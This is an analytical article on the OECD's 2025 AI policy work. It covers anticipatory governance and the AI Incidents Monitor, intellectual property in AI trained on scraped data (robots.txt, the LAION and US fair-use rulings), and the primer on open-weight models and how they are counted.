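# OECD AI policy in 2025: anticipatory governance, scraped data, open-weight models and company risk reporting

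## How the OECD makes AI policy, and its paper on anticipatory governance

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It gathers statistics, compares national policies and drafts standards for its members to adopt, but it cannot fine companies or overrule parliaments. Its standards on artificial intelligence (AI) are soft law, meaning principles, recommendations and codes that states or companies agree to follow, with no legal penalty for breaking them. It also publishes a large amount of analysis related to these standards. Its work in 2025 included a paper on anticipatory governance, a paper on AI trained on scraped data, a primer for policymakers on AI openness, and a public website where AI developers report how they manage risk. All four are non-binding, so they have an effect only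 if governments and companies choose to use them.

Forty-two countries adopted the OECD AI Principles in 2019, and the OECD revised them in May 2024. They consist of five values, covering matters such as human rights and transparency, and five recommendations to governments. According to *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their laws, rules or guidance. The definition covers any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings. When legislators put this definition in a statute, they make a piece of soft law binding, which is about as much influence as an organisation that cannot pass laws can hope for.

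An AI model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs. Training data is the text, images or other material a model learns from. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and training consists of adjusting them (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*).

### Committees and papers

National officials direct much of the OECD's AI work through the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which oversees that work for the Digital Policy Committee. Member governments nominate the working party's members, and representatives of other stakeholder groups also take part. An informal network of more than 400 experts from government, business, universities, trade unions and civil society advises the working party. The intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI combined its work with the OECD's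 in July 2024, and the two then began to merge their expert networks.

The incident-reporting framework went through a typical process. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) records that an expert group discussed drafts at four meetings between February and October 2024. AIGO considered the text in June, the Global Partnership's plenary discussed it in November, and the Partnership approved it in writing on 13 December. The final document is dated 3 March 2025, about thirteen months after the first meeting. That is a long time in AI, and a text that has to satisfy so many delegations tends to become less forceful.

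The OECD nonetheless publishes a great deal on AI. RePEc, a catalogue of economics research, lists 22 items in the OECD's AI Papers series for 2025, from No. 31 to No. 52, or one every two to three weeks.

Several of the OECD's main AI outputs in 2025 lie outside governance in the narrow sense. The AI Capability Indicators, released as a beta version, rate AI systems from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language and physical manipulation. The incident-reporting framework came out around the start of March. On 18 September the OECD launched *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which examines 200 examples of government use across 11 core functions, according to a publication list the OECD (2025) circulated in October. Other papers estimated productivity gains from AI in the G7 economies, surveyed employers about management by algorithm, and measured how much public cloud computing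 is located in each country.

### The five elements

Anticipatory governance means preparing rules and institutions for a technology before anyone knows its effects, and adjusting them as evidence arrives. In 2024 the OECD set out a framework for doing this with any emerging technology. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. *Steering AI's Future* applies the framework to AI. The Digital Policy Committee approved the paper on 13 December 2024, and the OECD published it on 7 February 2025.

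Perset and colleagues want governments to agree on guiding values, keep forums open for debating how to apply them, and build the results into every stage of an AI system's life. The AI Principles supply the values. An online OECD catalogue of tools and metrics is meant to help with putting them into practice, though Perset and colleagues concede that practitioners struggle to find the right tools and struggle even more to tell which ones work.

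Stakeholder engagement has three levels: informing people, consulting them, and working with them on a shared decision. A government should consult citizens only when they can still change the outcome, its leaders are willing to consider their input, and there is enough money and time to use it.

The chapter on international co-operation mostly lists organisations and initiatives, from the United Nations and regional bodies to the G7's Hiroshima Process, with its voluntary code of conduct for AI developers as one example. It also recommends that national and international systems fit together. The paper describes more mechanisms for strategic intelligence and agile regulation.

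### The incident monitor

Strategic intelligence is the collection and analysis of information for long-term decisions. Perset and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Sentinel monitoring scans news, social media and research for weak signals, which are small, early signs of something that might later matter a great deal. Real-time monitoring continuously tracks events already under way. Perset and colleagues give the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), launched in November 2023, as an example of both.

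AIM depends on the definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The sorting is automatic, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps in use since November 2024. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards those that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o uses a summary of each remaining event to sort it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The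 same models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard, even if the summary suggested otherwise. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and tags from three articles in different outlets. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar entries already in the database, and o3-mini determines whether the event belongs with one of them. The page gives the number of incidents and hazards identified each day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

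At the end of June 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 16,133 entries. Three of the 16 newest were tools for preventing harm that had been labelled "AI hazard": cameras that help lifeguards in German swimming pools notice people in trouble, a disaster-mapping platform in a South Korean city, and an app by Mexican students that predicts forest fires. According to the machine-written explanation for the fire app, its use could "plausibly lead to preventing" an incident, which is the opposite of the definition of a hazard. Sixteen entries are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake is systematic enough to worry anyone who wants to count hazards.

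Incidents are hard to count. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single AIM entry, labelled as one incident, but it records an article about a whole year of deepfakes. The trend can also depend on the measure used. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that the separate, crowd-sourced AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and had passed its 2024 total by October 2025. On AIM's front page, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which can happen even while their number rises.

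Perset and colleagues acknowledge AIM's biggest weakness, its reliance on the media alone, which they say probably yields "incomplete and possibly non-representative information". When the OECD launched the monitor, it called media-reported incidents "only the tip of the iceberg". To address this, it planned to accept submissions from the public and add court rulings and regulators' decisions. In September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents* page still described a monitor of incidents "as reported in the press" and called it "not the final product".

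Such submissions would use a form called the common reporting framework. Perset and colleagues took 88 criteria from four existing schemes and cut them to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, the submitter's identity, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. If regulators in different countries collected the same seven facts, they could at least compare cases, which they cannot do well from newspaper stories.

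AIM is therefore useful but noisy as a real-time monitor. The claim that it is also a sentinel looks weaker, because a database built from news coverage can contain a weak signal only after a journalist has reported it. The paper's illustration of weak signals relies on an item about how "gun-toting robot dogs" could become weapons of mass destruction, and a reader could have found that item without a monitoring system.

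### The AI Futures group

To look further ahead, the OECD relies on strategic foresight, the structured exploration of several plausible futures. Its expert group on AI Futures has worked this way since July 2023. The group reviewed the literature, held expert discussions and asked the public for views. Its members also answered a survey and worked through scenarios of good and bad futures, according to a meeting summary from the OECD (2024). From this work, the group listed 21 potential benefits, 38 potential risks and 66 potential policy options, then picked ten priorities of each kind.

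The priority risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation, races between developers who skimp on safety, AI systems whose objectives do not match human preferences, and governments that cannot keep up. The list is sensible, but the policy options are less developed. *Steering AI's Future* lists them as phrases in a box, one of which is, in full, "mitigate excessive power concentration", and gives no costs or responsible bodies.

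The wording also softens as a text gets closer to committee approval. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a web article that carries a disclaimer about official views, says "red line" uses of AI "should be explicitly banned". The version that the Digital Policy Committee approved says governments might "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" them.

### Sandboxes and business conduct

Agile regulation means rules that regulators test and revise as they learn. Its most concrete instrument is the regulatory sandbox. A regulator admits a firm with a new product, waives certain legal requirements for a limited period, typically about six months, and gives the firm legal support tailored to the project. Data from the trial help the regulator decide whether the existing law needs to change.

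Perset and colleagues describe the benefits and risks of sandboxes for regulators, firms and consumers. Regulators learn from real products and can spot rules that block innovation or leave people unsafe. Firms reach the market sooner, learn which technologies are off limits and can raise capital more easily. Consumers may get better and safer products. But regulators often lack technical expertise, and AI products fall under several authorities. Admission criteria are hard for regulators to set and for firms to understand, and places are limited. A badly run sandbox can harm the consumers whom the waived rules protected.

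Norway's data protection authority opened a sandbox in autumn 2020 for AI projects that use personal data. Singapore started one for generative AI in October 2023, and Spain built one to prepare firms for the EU AI Act. Perset and colleagues describe the aims of these sandboxes but don't report any results, although their sources include an evaluation of the Norwegian one.

The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which date from 1976, are less fashionable but may have more force. Under them, companies should look for harms in their own operations and business relationships, and use their leverage over whoever causes them. For AI, this would apply to investors, data suppliers and hardware makers as well as developers. The guidelines are voluntary, but a voluntary standard can become a requirement in practice, as happened in the gold trade. The London Bullion Market Association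 and exchanges in Dubai, Istanbul and India all require traders to show that they apply the OECD's standards on responsible business. The owners of the marketplace made compliance a condition of entry, so no legislation was needed. Perset and colleagues suggest that AI could converge in a similar way, but they do not identify a gatekeeper that could play the exchanges' part, so it is unclear how this would happen.

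### A wave of voice-cloning fraud

Suppose that callers in a country of ten million people begin to use cloned voices of children and grandchildren to beg for urgent bank transfers, and that the police receive several thousand complaints within a month. This scam is real, and the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Target Elderly, Leading to Financial Losses* (2023), an AIM entry, describes it as it stood in March 2023. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Silent Call Phone Scams in France* (2026) describes a later variant, in which fraudsters place silent calls, record whoever answers, and use the cloned voice on that person's contacts.

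The guiding values give little help, because nobody disputes that fraud is wrong. It is harder to decide what to do about voice-cloning software that also has honest uses, such as dubbing films or restoring speech to people who have lost it. The Principles list privacy, security and innovation without ranking them.

Strategic intelligence helps more. A minister could see from AIM that other countries have had the same problem, and fraud is on the AI Futures group's list of priority risks. But AIM launched eight months after the date of that first entry, so nobody could have used it as an early warning. The French entry is tagged for privacy, digital security, finance and economic harm, but its summary doesn't give the number of victims, the sum lost or the name of the cloning tool. The common reporting framework has optional fields for losses and for the system involved, so a government that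 adopted it could collect these facts at home. However, Perset and colleagues state that the framework gives no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action, and *Steering AI's Future* sets no threshold at which a signal should trigger a response.

The advice on engagement is usable: a government should involve banks, phone companies, software makers and groups for older people before it decides, and only if they can affect the decision. Under agile regulation, a bank could test a voice-checking system in a sandbox, with a temporary waiver from a data protection rule. That might help with defence, but it would not restrain the fraudsters. Victims care most about who bears the loss. The relevant option here is to "establish clearer rules, including on liability", but a government in this position already knows it needs a clearer rule and wants to know which one to adopt.

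If the calls come from abroad, the government needs help from foreign police and phone companies. The chapter on co-operation names more than a dozen organisations and initiatives, but does not identify any of them as the one to ask for this help.

So the method would help this government notice the problem, describe it in comparable terms and invite the right people to discuss it, but the government would still have to make the substantive choices.

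### The OECD as its own example

*Steering AI's Future* illustrates its first three elements mainly with the OECD's own work. The examples for guiding values are the OECD's Principles, policy website and catalogue. Those for strategic intelligence are its monitor and expert group, and those for engagement are mainly its blog, working party and network. The paper also cites work from outside the OECD, namely a public consultation platform called Polis, a citizen-service chatbot in Colombia, the three sandboxes, and technical standards from American and international bodies. A sceptic could fairly call the paper promotional on the first three elements, but that criticism is much weaker for agile regulation and international co-operation.

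In its abstract, the paper claims only to map "existing OECD and related initiatives". Its executive summary acknowledges that it draws mainly on the OECD's own experience, that many efforts are still new and that "much more remains to be done". The paper also warns that monitoring systems have trouble with data quality and with projecting weak signals into the future.

The lack of any measure of success is harder to excuse. Perset and colleagues recommend that regulators set "clear goals and performance indicators", but offer none for anticipatory governance itself. They report "significant progress" without a baseline. They say foresight aims to widen the range of futures that people consider, rather than to get the future right. That aim is reasonable, but it makes failure almost impossible to detect. They could have run a simple test by taking a few AI harms from recent years, checking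 when the first signal of each appeared, and asking whether anticipatory governance led any government to act on it sooner.

### Foresight since then

Later OECD work adds some detail on method. In November 2025, the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, drew on 167 foresight experts in 55 countries to examine how their profession uses AI. The Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reported that the research found three levels of use and unease about bias.

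In February 2026 the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted AIM's data into 14 themes and tracked how each theme's share of coverage changed. This is a more honest use of the monitor than counting harms, because AIM records press attention.

The scenarios paper by Hobbs and colleagues, dated 3 February 2026, goes furthest. It describes four paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and scores each with the Capability Indicators. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 still do tasks that take a person hours, with a lot of help. If it continues, they handle many professional digital tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities and conclude that they could not rule out any of the four on the evidence. The scenarios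 are more useful than a list of 38 risks, because a ministry can test a policy against a described level of capability. But the paper's evidence stops in October 2025, and AI systems have since moved well past the level at which they stall in the first scenario.

Governments have begun to do this for themselves. In June 2026 the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* set out five scenarios under three technological trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but never stalls.

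## The paper on AI trained on scraped data

The OECD's *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data* came out on 9 February 2025, two days after the paper on anticipatory governance. By then, AI developers had copied a large part of the public web to train their models, and dozens of lawsuits over the copying were pending in the United States alone. AIGO had discussed the subject in November 2023 and June 2024, and the Global Partnership on AI approved the text on 30 January 2025.

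Developers scrape the web because it is enormous and mostly free to read. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, held more than 300 billion of them in early 2026, according to *Rethinking AI data*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Google's C4 text dataset is a filtered version of that archive. Scraping software can't easily distinguish copyrighted pages from ones that are free to use, partly because many sites don't label their licences properly.

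### Scraping, crawling and mining

The OECD's working definition of data scraping is the automated extraction of information from third-party websites, databases or social media platforms. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the OECD identifies three features of the practice. Scraping is automated, so it takes little human effort. It is scalable, so the same tools can collect far more than a person could copy by hand, from many sources at once. And it often happens without coordination between the scraper and the data's host, which causes most of the problems. A developer that pays a newspaper for its archive also collects a lot of text automatically, but with the newspaper's agreement.

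*OECD Report on Artificial Intelligence, Data Scraping and the Challenges* (2025), by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, and *Paper on "data scraping" by OECD*, a post on an open-source forum, both quote a narrower definition, which covers only the automatic collection of "AI training data" from websites, databases or other sources. A company that scrapes airline prices for a comparison site falls under the broader definition but not this one. The discrepancy is awkward because one aim of the OECD paper was to give policymakers a shared vocabulary.

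A crawler is a program that follows links through the web, usually to build an index or an archive. Scraping means extracting content to use elsewhere. In practice, crawling and scraping overlap, since a crawler that saves the content it visits is also scraping. The OECD counts crawling as a scraping technique.

Text and data mining differs from scraping, which is the collection of data. EU copyright law defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. A company can mine data that it has licensed without scraping anything. Several copyright laws make an exception for mining, but anyone who scrapes data and wants to rely on such an exception has to show that the copying served the analysis.

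### Who is affected, and which rights are at stake

The OECD's article about the paper, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, lists five groups with a stake in scraping. Creators and other rights holders have had their work copied. Research institutions scrape data for their work, and a blanket ban would hurt them. Aggregators such as Common Crawl collect data and pass it on, free or for a fee, and AI developers train on it. Technology companies and platforms can be both sources and scrapers, so they have mixed interests. X changed its terms in June 2025 to bar outsiders from training on its posts, while xAI uses those posts to train its own model, Grok.

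Copyright is the main right at stake, because a developer has to copy works to train on them. *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that copyright in the EU lasts for 70 years after the author's death and covers social media posts as well as novels. The EU also has a separate database right, which lasts for 15 years and protects a substantial investment in assembling a collection. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, so it matters mainly when confidential material has leaked onto the web.

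The other rights concern a model's output at least as much as its training. Trade mark law applies when a model reproduces a brand. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that Stability AI had infringed Getty Images' trade marks in a few cases, because its image generator produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. Publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. Moral rights let authors insist on credit and object to distortions of their work, and a scraper can easily separate a photo from the photographer's name.

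Many websites also forbid scraping in their terms of service, but courts in different countries disagree about when those terms form a contract with a visitor who never clicked "agree".

### How robots.txt works

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. Each entry names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. A compliant crawler fetches this file first, finds the entry that applies to it and skips the listed pages. An entry can also address all crawlers, but that would keep out search engines too. An owner who objects only to AI training therefore has to name the AI crawlers one by one, and Constantin and colleagues point out that nobody has a full list of those run by smaller developers.

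Compliance with the file is voluntary, because the server will normally send its pages to any program that requests them. A dishonest operator can ignore the file or give the crawler a false name. Site owners can install real barriers, but these cost money and can make a site worse for ordinary visitors. Blocking AI crawlers may also keep a site out of chatbots' answers, and a growing share of websites' visitors come from chatbots.

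The OECD also found that many sites have a robots.txt file that doesn't match their terms of service. The terms may prohibit all automated copying while the file allows it, and crawlers read only the file. Some of this is carelessness, but the format is also too crude. A site can use it to ask crawlers not to visit a page, but not to allow research while forbidding commercial training. Another limit is that the site's owner controls the file, and often doesn't own the work published there.

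### A photographer's pictures in three countries

Suppose a photographer sells pictures through a stock agency whose terms of service forbid automated downloading. A non-profit aggregator in Germany downloads the pictures, checks them against their captions and publishes a free list of links and captions. A developer in California uses the list to download the pictures again, trains an image generator on them and offers it to customers in Japan. Copyright is territorial, so the photographer has three separate disputes.

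In Germany, the aggregator can rely on the mining exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works to which they have lawful access to mine them for scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out. Anyone else, including a company, may mine works unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right, in a machine-readable way if the material is online.

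This part of the example closely follows a real case. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures from an agency's website while building its LAION-5B image dataset. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION, treating the creation of a free, public dataset as scientific research even though companies could also use it. The judges did not need to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid opt-out, but they suggested that a sentence in plain English might be enough, since software can now interpret one.

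The Hamburg appeal court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and took a stricter view of what counts as an opt-out. It held that the agency's wording was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy, so LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the research exception. The photographer in the example would therefore probably lose in Germany. A correct robots.txt file on the agency's site might rule out the general exception, but the research exception would still protect the aggregator. Both rulings concern making a dataset and leave open whether a company may train a commercial model on it.

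The United States has no specific exception for mining. The Californian developer would plead fair use, a defence in which a judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, a federal judge found that training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, mainly because the authors had produced too little evidence of market harm, and warned that better-prepared plaintiffs might often win. In February 2025, a Delaware court had rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on material from its competitor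 Thomson Reuters.

The photographer's best argument in California would be market harm, because an image generator can produce the same kind of generic picture that stock agencies sell. That harm is easier to show for stock photography than for most novels. The piracy argument would not help much, because the pictures were on an open website. The outcome is hard to predict. *Is It Legal for AI to Train on Your Data?* (2026), a guide on The AI Downside, an anonymous blog critical of AI, still called the law "far from settled" in August 2026.

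Japan's copyright law lets people use a work for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying what it expresses, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. National Law Review's *OECD Report on Data Scraping and AI* (2025) omits these conditions and says the law declares that training is not an infringement. The exception matters little here because the developer trained the model in California. That leaves the output for a Japanese court to consider. If the generator produces a picture that closely resembles one of the photographer's, ordinary copyright law applies, and the exception for analysis is no defence.

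So the same pictures might be free to copy in Germany, the subject of a long lawsuit in California and protected in Japan only against close imitation. Harmonising these laws would take many years, if governments managed it at all, which is the OECD's main reason for proposing measures that don't require new legislation.

### The four proposals

The OECD suggests four measures that governments can combine: a voluntary code of conduct, standard technical tools, standard contract terms and awareness-raising. Lee Tiedrich, who co-chaired the expert project behind the paper, had outlined all four in *The AI data scraping challenge* in early 2024.

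The code would have general provisions for everyone and separate duties for aggregators and for those who use scraped data. The suggested duties for developers and other users cover how they acquire data, which technical safeguards they build, and what they tell their customers about acceptable use. Aggregators often publish data without stating its source or the terms of use, so the obvious duty for them would be to document both. The code might also include a registry of participants to help monitor compliance. The photographer could use it to check whether the aggregator had signed, but not whether it had copied a particular picture.

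The technical tools would control access to data, monitor contracts automatically and pay rights holders directly. Work by Constantin and colleagues suggests this is still far off. They argue that an effective opt-out should apply to all AI crawlers at once, attach to each individual work, follow a common standard and let the owner set licensing conditions. Robots.txt does poorly on most of these criteria. Newer formats such as ai.txt and TDMRep let owners set more detailed preferences, but a preference stored on a website is lost when someone copies a picture from it. Owners can embed the preference in the picture file, where it stays with each copy unless someone removes it, but plain text has no place to store it. Public registries that identify works by web address can't recognise a work that appears at another address. A more promising method, ISCC, computes a code from the content,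 so a developer could check an unlabelled picture against a list of works whose owners have opted out.

Payment is harder still if it is meant to reflect how much each work contributed to a model's output. The theoretically sound way to measure this is to retrain the model without the work and compare the results, which for a large model would mean millions of expensive training runs. Approximations exist, but they are also expensive and don't yet work reliably at that scale. For now, a flat fee for access is feasible but a fair royalty for each generated image is not.

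Standard contract terms look more useful. They would give both sides an optional starting point, with different versions for research and commercial use, so they wouldn't have to negotiate every clause. Large publishers hardly need this, since Constantin and colleagues count more than 30 licensing agreements between major publishers and AI companies in 2024. Smaller publishers and individual creators have mostly missed out because they can't afford the lawyers. A standard licence could let the photographer's agency sell access to its whole catalogue at a modest cost, if the developer has a reason to buy.

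Awareness-raising would teach rights holders how to protect their work, and teach users of AI systems to avoid prompts that get around safeguards. This is reasonable but would probably achieve little. Kneschke already knew enough about his rights to sue LAION, and he still lost the case.

### Would voluntary measures work?

The best argument for a code is that it can require more than the law does. German law lets the non-profit aggregator ignore an opt-out, but a code could require both the aggregator and the developer in California to respect one, without either country changing its law. A code can also cover both privacy and copyright, and its signatories can revise it faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Tiedrich notes that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and many people with a grievance can't afford one.

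Tiedrich also points to successful precedents, in particular the standard clauses that companies use when they send personal data across borders. But those clauses succeeded because European privacy law restricts such transfers unless the companies provide safeguards, and signing the clauses is one of the easiest ways to do that. Creative Commons licences, another of Tiedrich's examples, similarly rest on copyright. In both cases, people adopted standard terms because the law would otherwise have restricted what they could do. A scraper has much less to gain from a standard licence where a court has already held that it may copy for free.

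This is the main weakness of the OECD's approach, because a voluntary code needs the consent of the companies that gain most from scraping. National Law Review similarly argues that voluntary commitments work only if everyone adopts them, and that bad actors are unlikely to. Robots.txt, also a voluntary code, worked fairly well while most crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent visitors back to the sites they copied. Companies that collect training data have no similar exchange with sites to give them a reason to comply.

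The UK government also convened a working group to write a code on copyright and AI. The group failed to reach an agreement, even though it had only one country and one copyright law to consider and had the government's involvement. An international code would have none of these advantages.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) says bluntly that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for its owners, and that no rule can maximise both. Biga favours the EU's opt-out, provided that reservations are standardised and machine-readable, and notes that copyright still protects creators against infringing outputs. Readers can discount this conclusion because of Meta's funding, but the description of the trade-off seems right, and the OECD's language of balancing innovation and protection tends to hide it.

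### What followed

The OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training* (October 2025) is a taxonomy of the ways developers obtain data. According to CADE's *OECD publishes policy paper on mapping data collection mechanism for AI training*, it has two main branches, data that developers collect directly from people and organisations and data that they get from third parties. Within these it distinguishes mechanisms such as voluntary donations, commercial licences, open datasets and scraping. The taxonomy helps legislators regulate one mechanism without accidentally covering the others, but it doesn't settle what obligations the parties have to each other.

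The report by Constantin and colleagues came from VIADUCT, a project associated with the Global Partnership and run by the French research institute Inria. It is dated December 2025 and appeared on the OECD's website in early 2026. The team held 25 interviews and two workshops with data holders, developers, intermediaries and experts. The researchers conclude that the many competing opt-out methods make compliance difficult for developers and give them an excuse not to comply. As a remedy, they propose "ethical data sharing", which must be lawful, trustworthy and fair to both sides, and they plan to test it in particular sectors. The report deals only with EU law, and OECD members did not approve it.

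Courts and governments have moved faster, in several directions. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, while the High Court in London held in the Getty case that Stability AI's model was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs. In March 2026 the UK government retreated from the mining exception with an opt-out that it had called its preferred option in December 2024. In July the EU's data protection board, the EDPB, adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. The guidelines suggest that developers leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, which could give an objection some legal weight wherever the scraped material includes personal data, as portraits do.

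Nobody appears to have drawn up the code of conduct that the OECD proposed. The closest OECD-affiliated document is the *Guidelines for Scraping or Collecting Publicly Accessible Data*, which the Global Partnership's intellectual property committee prepared and the OECD posted on its AI website in May 2025. It consists of two graphics, one listing general dos and don'ts and the other listing copyright exceptions that may apply in different jurisdictions. It has no registry or signatories. In the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the G7 asks developers to protect intellectual property in their training data, but only in general terms.

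The EU has come closer with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's copyright chapter promise to obey robots.txt and not to circumvent technical barriers when they crawl the web. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But the EU's AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy whether they sign or not, and the code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. The OECD can't offer companies that incentive. The EU's code covers only the developers of models, so an aggregator like the one in the example would still have no code to sign.

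## The primer on AI openness

Developers of AI models have to decide how much of each model to release. Some companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study or change the model. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, supplies terms for these choices and describes their benefits and risks. AIGO discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024, and the Global Partnership approved the text on 25 June 2025. The OECD published it on 14 August, and it mentions gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI had released nine days earlier.

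### Why "open source" is misleading

Software is open source when its source code, the instructions programmers wrote, is public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share it. An AI model has more parts: the code for training it, the code for running it (inference code), the weights, the training data and the documentation. A developer can publish or withhold each part separately, so users can't tell from the label "open source" which parts they will get.

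The weights matter most to anyone who wants to use the model. With the weights and the architecture (the model's basic design), a competent programmer can write any missing inference code, or ask a chatbot to write it. Code without weights is much less useful, because few organisations have the computers to retrain an advanced model. Licences meant for source code don't directly apply to weights.

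Two organisations have tried to define open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, bases its definition on people's freedom to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. They must also have access to the form of the system best suited to modification. The Linux Foundation bases its definition on what the developer releases, which must include the architecture, the weights and information about the training data, under licences that impose no restrictions. Neither definition requires the developer to publish all of the training data.

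The OECD presents the Linux Foundation's definition, unlike the OSI's, as involving sharing information about components. This overstates the difference, because people can hardly study or modify a system without receiving some of its parts. The OECD also calls the OSI's definition a draft, although the OSI had released it in 2024, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

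The Linux Foundation also has a Model Openness Framework, which sorts releases into three classes by checking 17 components and their licences. Class III, "Open Model", is the minimum and requires the architecture, the weights and basic documentation. That is enough to use the model and build on it, but it reveals little about how the developer made it. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model, plus key datasets, so outsiders can check the developer's claims. Class I, "Open Science", adds the raw training data, a detailed research paper, logs, and copies of the weights from various stages of training.

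The primer uses a simpler category, the open-weight model, which is a foundation model whose trained weights, at least, the public can download. The OECD leaves licensing out of the definition because of its legal complexity, so the category includes both Meta's Llama models, whose licences restrict their use, and models that anyone may use for anything. That is reasonable if the concern is misuse, since a licence won't stop someone who means harm. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's terms prohibited. But a company that wants to build a product on a model needs to know whether the licence lets it sell the result.

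In May 2026 the G7 (2026) filled this gap with a non-binding, four-tier typology. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes everything. "Open Source AI" lets the developer withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights AI" means weights and the code to run them under an open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" means the same under a restrictive one. A Llama model is therefore open-weight in the OECD's sense but only "weights available" in the G7's. This is a poor result for work meant mainly to create a shared vocabulary, especially as the two bodies work closely together.

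The Open Source Initiative (OSI) helped to draft the G7 text. A 2025 post on its blog had argued that openness is binary, whereas the G7's ministers describe it as a spectrum. The OSI's involvement still makes programmers more likely to accept the new labels. The labels matter because calling a model "open" helps to market it, and because the EU's AI Act exempts some open models from some of its obligations.

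### Models on offer and models in use

The OECD counts models with an experimental internal database, AIKoD (AI Knowledge on Demand). It covers models that cloud companies sell through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's machines. The data come from the companies' public websites and, for earlier months, archived copies of them. In May 2025 the database covered 51 providers in 11 countries, which sold models from developers in 14 countries.

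A model counts as open-weight if its developer labels it that way or if its weights are on a download site such as Hugging Face. It also counts if another company sells it and has no known partnership with the developer. Experts check the doubtful cases by hand. The database leaves out versions modified by other developers and models that people run only on their own machines, and the OECD warns that the database may miss providers in China. By this count, about 55% of the models on sale in April 2025 were open-weight.

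The primer's executive summary describes this as "over half of the market". But the figure is a share of the different models on offer, not of their use. A supermarket can stock 55 obscure brands of cola out of 100 and still sell mostly Coca-Cola. The count may also favour open models regardless of demand, because any cloud company can keep listing an old open model, while the developer of a closed one can retire it everywhere.

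The OECD acknowledges in the primer's conclusions that it examined availability and that actual use needs further research. It had not solved this problem a year later. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counted 453 active text models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024, but described market-share data as difficult to obtain.

Others have tried to measure use, with different results. *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (Eastwood, January 2026) reported on research that found closed models accounted for about 80% of usage. *State of AI* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. It measured use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and found that open-weight models accounted for about a third of the total by late 2025.

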